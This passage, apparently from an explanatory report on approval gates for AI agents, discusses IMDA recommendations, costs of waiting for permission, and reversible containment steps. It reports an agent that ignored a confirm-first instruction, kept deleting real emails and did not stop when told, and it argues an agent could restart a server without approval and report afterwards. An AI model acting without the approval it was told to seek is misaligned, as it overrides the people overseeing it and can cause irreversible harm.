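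The approval gate must also be outside the agent's control. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting real emails anyway and did not stop when told to. IMDA recommends enforcing approval in the surrounding system, since an agent can ignore or lose track of a written instruction.

### When waiting does harm

Waiting for approval can do more harm than acting without it. If a shop loses $500 a minute while its website is down, a 20-minute wait for permission to restart the server costs $10,000. With *p* at 0.1% and *q* at 0.6, requiring approval would be worth that delay only if a wrong restart caused more than $16 million in unrecoverable losses. The agent should restart the server immediately and tell someone afterwards.

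IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. This is sensible for actions on a customer list, which can usually wait until morning. For actions on the website, a refusal from 03:00 until staff arrive at 09:00 would cost $180,000. Operators should decide in advance what happens to each kind of action if nobody answers, and add a second on-call reviewer for actions where neither refusal nor automatic approval is acceptable.

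Urgency can also make a wrong action more likely. An agent responding to an attack may try to revoke credentials or delete infected machines, and some of these steps are irreversible. Revoking a stolen token in the attack of 11 May 2026 could have triggered the deletion of the user's files. Where possible, the agent should first take a reversible step, such as disconnecting a machine from the network or suspending an account. This contains the harm immediately and gives a person time to approve the permanent step.
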